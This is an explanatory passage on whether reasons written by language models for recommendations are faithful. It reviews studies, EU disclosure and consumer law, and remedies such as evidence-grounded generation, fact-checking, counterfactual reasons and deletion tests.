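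Park and colleagues, who work at the South Korean telecoms company SK Telecom, report on a language model that recommends items to the company's customers and writes its reason before each recommendation. Customers clicked on its recommendations 1.48 times as often as on items picked by staff, and 1.61 times as often as on items picked by an older program. The staff's and the older program's picks came without reasons, so the higher click rate could be due to the reasons, the choice of items or both.

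Accepting a recommendation on a dating site can involve expense or emotional strain. *Paper Session 1*, from the programme of the 2018 RecSys conference on recommender systems, summarises experiments with 287 people on simulated and real dating platforms. Some recommendations explained only why the match would suit the recipient, while others also explained why it would suit the other person. The two-sided explanations worked better when accepting involved significant expense or emotional strain, and worse when it involved almost none. If this holds elsewhere, the kind of reason that persuades people to play a free song may not persuade them to make an expensive purchase.

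### What the clicks leave out

The tests on live services are better evidence than any laboratory experiment could be that written reasons change what people do when they shop or listen for their own purposes, at least if the reason contains information about the item or the user. The JD.com test is the strongest evidence because it varied the text and kept the recommender the same.

A higher click rate does not show whether personalised reasons benefited users. At the rates on JD.com, 10,000 viewings bring 434 clicks with personalised reasons and 320 without. The click rate would be the same whether shoppers were glad of nearly all the 114 extra clicks or regretted most of them. Finding out would require later evidence, such as returned products, abandoned songs or, as in the Facebook experiment with music, a rating given days afterwards.

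Clicks also don't measure whether the reason was true. None of these tests showed some users a faithful reason and others an invented one for the same item. A large service could run that comparison in a few days, but it would have to deliberately deceive some customers, and it might find that the invented reasons sell more.

Companies also decide which results to publish. Suppose a service tries 20 wordings, none of which has any effect, and tests each at the usual 5% threshold. Half of the false alarms will be in the company's favour, so the chance of at least one favourable "significant" result is

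1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The company could then announce that wording and never mention the other 19. There is no evidence that Spotify or SK Telecom did this. But readers can't rule it out, and even honest companies have more reason to write up a success than a failure. The published effects are therefore probably larger than the typical ones.

### What EU law requires services to disclose

Outsiders could check more if services had to disclose how they choose what to recommend, as the European Union partly requires. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, explain the relative importance of each, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

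The article requires these parameters to explain why the platform suggests certain information to the user, but the platform must describe only the system, not each recommendation. The hypothetical film recommender from earlier could comply by stating in its terms that it ranks films by this week's viewing figures and the user's ratings for the same director. If its language model then wrote "Recommended because you gave *Gravity* five stars" beside *The Martian*, Article 27 would not prohibit the sentence. At best, a user who had read the terms might notice the contradiction.

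Article 27 applies only to platforms that publish material supplied by their users, such as marketplaces and social networks, and it exempts most small companies. A streaming service that offers only films it has licensed is probably not covered.

The same law does impose a duty for each advertisement. Article 26 requires platforms to label every advertisement, identify on whose behalf it is shown and who paid for it, and let users find, from the advertisement itself, the main parameters that determined who would see it. This rule could cover a studio's paid placement of *The Martian*, but it would not cover an ordinary recommendation of the same film.

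The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The right clearly applies when a company makes a decision without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of credit. A film recommendation will hardly ever be significant enough, though a recommendation about loans or jobs might be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the rule on when companies may fully automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

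Where the right does apply, the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story written afterwards would not be enough. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the company responsible for the check must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. It suggested that the company could describe how far different data would have changed the result, an idea much like the deletion test.

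Neither law therefore covers a false reason for recommending an ordinary film or product. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which may help a user who is shown a reason containing an invented viewing history. That requirement would do little in the stranded astronaut example, because the rating for *Gravity* is correct.

EU consumer law comes closer to prohibiting false reasons for recommendations. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from giving false information that is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. This ban could cover a false reason, but someone would have to show that the reason was likely to change what people buy. If a company advertises how many more clicks its reasons produce, those figures would be part of the evidence.

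## Tests of remedies

To make written reasons more truthful, a service can change what evidence the language model receives, how the system chooses what to recommend, which reasons pass inspection, or what users see. Researchers have tried all four, but few have measured whether users then made better choices.

### Writing from the recommender's own evidence

The most direct remedy is to give the language model the real basis for the recommendation. *FIRE* does this for hotels, restaurants and films in five steps:

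1. GPT-4.1-mini reads each past review and extracts what the reviewer wanted, such as variety in dining, and what the item offered, such as diverse food.
2. A program groups phrases with similar meanings, so that "good gym" and "well-equipped fitness room" count as one feature.
3. For each group, the program counts how many of a user's reviews mention it and adds up the ratings in those reviews. It does the same for each item.
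4. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, uses these numbers to predict whether the user will like the item, dislike it or feel neutral.
5. Another program works out how much each number contributed to the prediction, using SHAP values, which apply the idea of Shapley values to a model's inputs. GPT-4.1-mini receives the names of the most influential features and the predicted verdict, and writes 20 to 30 words that link a need of the user's to a feature of the item.

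Using readable features barely reduced accuracy. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the system scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants. The best older systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63.

The tests of the text are less convincing. One checks whether its tone matches the predicted verdict, but the prompt includes that verdict, so even "You'll love this hotel" would pass. Another compares the need and the feature in the text with those in the user's own review. For hotels, *FIRE* matched the need in 56% of cases and the feature in 24%, compared with 46% and 22% for the best older system. But its own developers argue that resembling a review doesn't make a text faithful.

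A better test would compare each text with the features the language model received, and count how many of those features the text mentions and how many others it adds. The system already produces the data for this.

Even a text that sticks to the supplied features can mislead. The program picks features by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. In an invented example, good service raises the prediction for a hotel by 0.4, noise lowers it by 0.3 and the gym raises it by 0.1, so the top two features are service and noise. The prompt, as the paper describes it, contains the features' names but not the direction of their effects, so a model writing a positive reason could turn "noise" into "quiet rooms".

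The language model also supplies the link between the user's need and the hotel's feature. A reason such as "it has a gym, and exercise is important to you" implies that the recommender matched the two. Separate SHAP values for the user's interest in exercise and the hotel's gym don't show whether it did. In one published failure, the text presents an attentive concierge and spacious bathrooms as a match for the user's expectations about dining.

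*CIRR* (2025) describes a system that writes from retrieved evidence, mostly the user's history and the item's attributes. In a test closer to the deletion test, the researchers removed key evidence, and the F1 score fell by 0.82, compared with 0.65 for a similar system. The evidence as a whole therefore mattered, but each cited item may not have. The texts cited 87% of the top evidence, which could make it harder to tell which piece was decisive. Participants in a 50-person study liked the citations because they could check them, but a citation lets a reader check only the facts.

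### Making the reason part of the choice

A language model can write the reason for a recommendation before choosing the item, instead of explaining a choice already made. Park and colleagues trained SK Telecom's recommender this way. They gave a large model such as GPT-4o a customer's purchase history and the next item the customer bought, and asked it why the item fitted. They discarded the incoherent answers and trained a smaller model on the rest to write a reason and then name the item.

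The model that wrote the training reasons already had the answer, so those reasons were justifications. The small model learned to produce the same kind of text before giving its answer.

On office products from Amazon, the system's first choice was right 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the best rival. Writing a reason helped, since the trained model's first choices were less accurate when it named an item without one. But the model may already lean towards an item and write a reason that leads to it, or the extra text may help regardless of its content. To find out, researchers would have to change "this customer buys baking supplies" to "this customer buys healthy snacks" in the reason and see whether the item changes, but Park and colleagues report no such test. GPT-4o gave about 76% of the reasons its top grade for quality, but it may also have written the examples that the trained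 model imitated.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, did change the reasons. Their system, NPRec, uses a language model to turn users' histories into short descriptions of taste, called guidelines, such as "Family-Oriented Themes". A small neural network then scores how well each guideline fits a user and the candidate items. To keep popularity from dominating, it subtracts the score that the guideline would get from popularity alone:

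adjusted score = full score − β × score from popularity alone

The researchers set β, the strength of the correction, separately for each dataset. In an invented example with β = 1, a guideline about 1990s drama has a full score of 0.8 and a score of 0.7 from popularity, so the correction leaves 0.1. A guideline about people overcoming adversity has scores of 0.6 and 0.2, which leaves 0.4, so it is selected. A language model receives the selected guidelines along with the user's history and picks an item. The user sees the same guidelines as the reason for the recommendation.

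In the test, Li and colleagues replaced the guidelines with others of similar length and format and changed nothing else. The top film changed in 97% of cases, and films moved 3.67 places on average. Systems that write their reasons after recommending necessarily scored zero, because their text never reaches the recommender.

The 97% is close to what random shuffling could produce. In the main experiments, each list had 20 candidates. If a change of wording shuffled such a list at random, the top film would change 95% of the time (19/20), and films would move 6.65 places on average. The rest of the list evidently kept some of its order, but the test can't show whether the top pick changed because the guidelines meant something different or because the prompt changed at all. Rewording the guidelines without changing their meaning would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't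 report doing so.

Their accuracy figures provide better evidence. The table shows recall, the average share of the items a user actually chose that appeared in GPT-3.5's top two.

| Items | No guidelines | Random guidelines | Guidelines matched to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| CDs | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Books | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

For CDs and books, random guidelines did worse than no guidelines. The model seems to have followed them even when they were wrong for the user, so their content probably affects its choice.

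A guideline is still only part of the real basis for a recommendation. The prompt also contains the user's history, and the network that selects the guidelines works with numerical codes that no guideline describes. Popularity may also play a part, since NPRec's top films were more popular on average than those of three of four rival methods designed to reduce popularity bias. A reason such as "Family-Oriented Themes" would include none of this. It would still have a practical use, because a service could let users delete a guideline they disagree with, and the recommendations would probably change.

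### Checking the text before anyone reads it

Whatever produced the text, a service can inspect it before displaying it. *HELM* extracts the claims about an item from each text, looks them up in a database and calculates

factual accuracy = confirmed claims / all claims

Twelve experts also rated how faithful the texts seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Source of the text | Confirmed claims | Experts' rating for faithfulness |
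|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.7% | 4.02 |
| P5, a model trained for recommendation | 84.3% | 3.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | 76.2% | 3.58 |
| Template | 97.1% | 3.78 |

The experts rated GPT-4 highest, although the template was far more accurate. Even people who know the field evidently need to look things up as well as read the text carefully.

The framework's formula doesn't support its developer's conclusion that 18.3% of GPT-4's explanations contained factual errors. A claim such as "a haunting atmosphere" lowers the score without being false, because it has no entry in a database. The models tested are also much less capable than current ones, which may make fewer mistakes.

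*HELM* checks claims about the item but not about the user, so a service also needs to check the user's log, where it should distinguish films the user watched from films they liked.

Maes and colleagues describe methods in which a second language model splits a text into statements, verifies each one, and blocks the text or adds a disclaimer if it fails. They warn that giving a language model correct information doesn't guarantee a correct text, since models sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead.

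A lookup can't test whether the stated reason led to the recommendation, as the stranded astronaut example showed, so the service also needs the deletion test. This test takes little computing with a factor model. When a language model chooses the items, each rerun takes about as much computing as a new recommendation, so a service might test only a sample of its texts. The designers would then learn how often their prompt produces unfaithful reasons, but this wouldn't protect users who read the untested texts.

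### Showing reasons against

A service can also change what it displays. Polleti, de Souza and Cozman (2020), in *Why should I not follow you?*, built a recommender that gives reasons for and against each item. It searches a network of facts for links between the user and the item. A red phone might share an operating system with a laptop the user bought, which is a reason for it. A reason against the red phone is a reason for one of the alternatives that doesn't also apply to the red phone:

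reasons against A = reasons for the alternatives − reasons for A

If the green phone has a long-lasting battery and the network lists no such battery for the red one, that counts against the red phone. This is only as reliable as the data, because the red phone's battery may be just as good but missing from the network.

In 100 simulated requests to a system that recommends university courses, the method found at least one reason against 85% of the recommendations and at least one reason for 79%. A stricter version, which required a reason to favour every alternative, found none.

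The researchers then showed 31 students a mock-up of an online phone shop. The students first saw one reason for each phone and made a choice. They then saw one reason for and one against, and chose again; 45% changed their choice. Most agreed that the second display gave them more confidence in the recommendations, and one wrote that it made them feel they were not "being misled".

Every student saw the one-sided display first, so some may have switched just because someone asked them again or gave them more information. The survey statements all favoured the second display, which made it easier to agree than disagree. Nobody measured which phone suited which student, so the 45% could include some who switched to a worse one.

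Reasons against an item can correct a one-sided picture of it, and in the experiment with exam problems, arguments on both sides were associated with the lowest rate of false trust. But including such reasons doesn't make the text faithful. Polleti and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show how the recommender chose the phones, and the students didn't find the two-sided display clearly more transparent. If the students trusted the recommender more because the text mentioned a weak battery, they based that trust on a text unrelated to the ranking.

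### Saying what would have changed the recommendation

Counterfactual reasons do describe the ranking. An example is "We recommended *John Wick* because you liked *Taken*. Otherwise, we would have recommended *Mean Girls*." The ACCENT method, described earlier, searches the user's history for the films to name. It estimates the effect of removing each film to avoid retraining the recommender for every possible set of films. The reason is faithful only if the estimate is right, and a service could rerun the recommender once to check.

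In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, Hasami and Mansoury report that ACCENT found no suitable set of items in the user's history, and so had no explanation to show, in 15% of cases for films and 27% for video games. Their filter, which first removes untypical items from the history, raised the failure rate for films to 21%. They tested only users with unusually popular or unusually obscure tastes, so the rates may differ for other users. A service needs to tell users when this happens, for example by saying "We could not trace this recommendation to a few items in your history." If it lets a language model invent a reason instead, users will not be able to tell the invented reasons from the faithful ones.

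A recommendation may also have several valid reasons. Removing *Taken* might change the recommendation, and so might removing *The Equalizer*. A user who sees only one of these reasons may think that the other film didn't matter.

The two researchers didn't test their reasons on users. They cite Shang, Feng and Shah (2022), who found that people preferred detailed counterfactual reasons to general statements about how a system works. That preference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that such reasons help people choose better.

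### Labelling a justification as a justification

If a service can't state the real basis for a recommendation, it can write "You may like this because" instead of "Recommended because", or add a note like the one suggested earlier.

Maes and colleagues report that labels saying AI wrote a text consistently reduce trust. They cite two large experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels on misleading AI-generated content made people less likely to believe it, though the effect varied greatly between labels. But such a label doesn't tell users whether the reason given for a recommendation is faithful, because both language models and people can give faithful or unfaithful reasons.

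A label that lowers trust in everything may even do harm. Suppose it makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow good and bad recommendations alike. By the earlier formula, if 80% of the recommendations are good, the share of right decisions changes by

(2 × 0.8 − 1) × (−10) = −6 points

If only 30% are good, the share rises by 4 points. A useful label would reduce reliance mainly when the recommendation is bad. One way to attempt this is to vary the wording with the recommender's confidence, as Maes and colleagues suggest, and describe uncertain picks less persuasively. This requires the recommender's confidence to be lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

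The experiments with "Sponsored" tags and with a chatbot that disclosed its purpose tested warnings about persuasion, which is a separate problem from unfounded reasons. A direct test would show people identical texts headed "Why we picked this", headed "Why you might like this" or with no heading, for both good and bad recommendations. It would compare how often people followed the good and the bad recommendations in each case.

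### Whether services would keep faithful reasons

All these remedies face the commercial objection that a service aiming for user satisfaction will drop faithful reasons if users prefer invented ones. Two studies give this some support. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, the true path through the graph got the lowest ratings. In *HELM*, experts scored the templates 2.87 for explanation quality, against 4.21 for GPT-4.

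But those faithful or accurate texts were also short and plain, which may explain part of their disadvantage. The templates did better on trust, scoring 3.52, behind GPT-4 at 3.89 but ahead of the other two language models. The experts valued the templates' predictability.

Making the reason part of the choice has the best chance of avoiding this drawback. Human raters judged how well the text supported the recommendation, on a scale from −1 to 1. For films, NPRec scored 0.62 and XRec, which writes its reasons afterwards, scored 0.58. For books, the scores were 0.78 and 0.72. With only 50 cases, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that raters liked the guidelines less. Li and colleagues also found that the guidelines made a language model's recommendations more accurate, so a service also has a practical reason to keep them. NPRec did not consistently beat conventional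 recommenders, however. Its top pick for films was right for 36% of users, against 34% for the best conventional system, but for CDs it was right for 26% against 32%.

It is unknown how much usefulness explanations lose when they are written from the recommender's evidence. The examples in *FIRE* mention "reliable service" and "quality", while an older system that draws on other guests' reviews mentions a leaky shower. A traveller would probably rather know about the shower. A recommendation service could include both kinds of detail, as long as it doesn't claim that the shower affected the ranking.

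Checking facts reduces user satisfaction only slightly because it leaves appealing but unfaithful reasons in place. Reasons against an item seem to please users, at least in one small study, but they address a different problem. The drawback of counterfactual reasons is that some recommendations have none. Labels lead people to ignore some good recommendations, and a team judged on clicks will be tempted to make the label smaller.

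Dropping faithful reasons can also just delay the problem. If the only real link between *Interstellar* and *Dark Water* is that both are dramas, an invented reason may get the user to watch the film, but it won't make them enjoy it. A service that measures satisfaction after the film would gain less from inventing reasons.

### Checking one reason

To see how the checks work together, take a hypothetical recommender that scores a film by adding a fixed number of points for each film the user has rated highly. The points reflect how often other people like both films. For *The Bourne Identity*, this user's history contributes

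0.05 (*Casino Royale*) + 0.50 (*Heat*) + 0.05 (*Notting Hill*) = 0.60

The best alternative scores 0.40 throughout, so *The Bourne Identity* ranks first. The language model, which receives only titles and ratings, writes: "Recommended because you gave *Casino Royale* five stars, and this is also a spy thriller."

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave *Casino Royale* five stars | Look in the user's log | True |
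| *The Bourne Identity* is a spy thriller | Look in the film database | True |
| The rating led to the recommendation | Remove the rating and run the recommender again | False: the score falls to 0.55, still above 0.40 |

The reason scores two out of two for factual accuracy because the lookup leaves the third claim out of the count. Removing both *Notting Hill* and *Casino Royale* still leaves 0.50, so *Notting Hill* isn't masking the influence of *Casino Royale* either. Removing *Heat* leaves only 0.10, and the recommendation disappears.

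The service could replace the text with "Recommended because you liked *Heat*, and many people who like *Heat* also like this film. It's a spy thriller, like *Casino Royale*." The new text keeps the fact that may help the user decide, and the reason it gives after "because" passes the test that the old reason failed.
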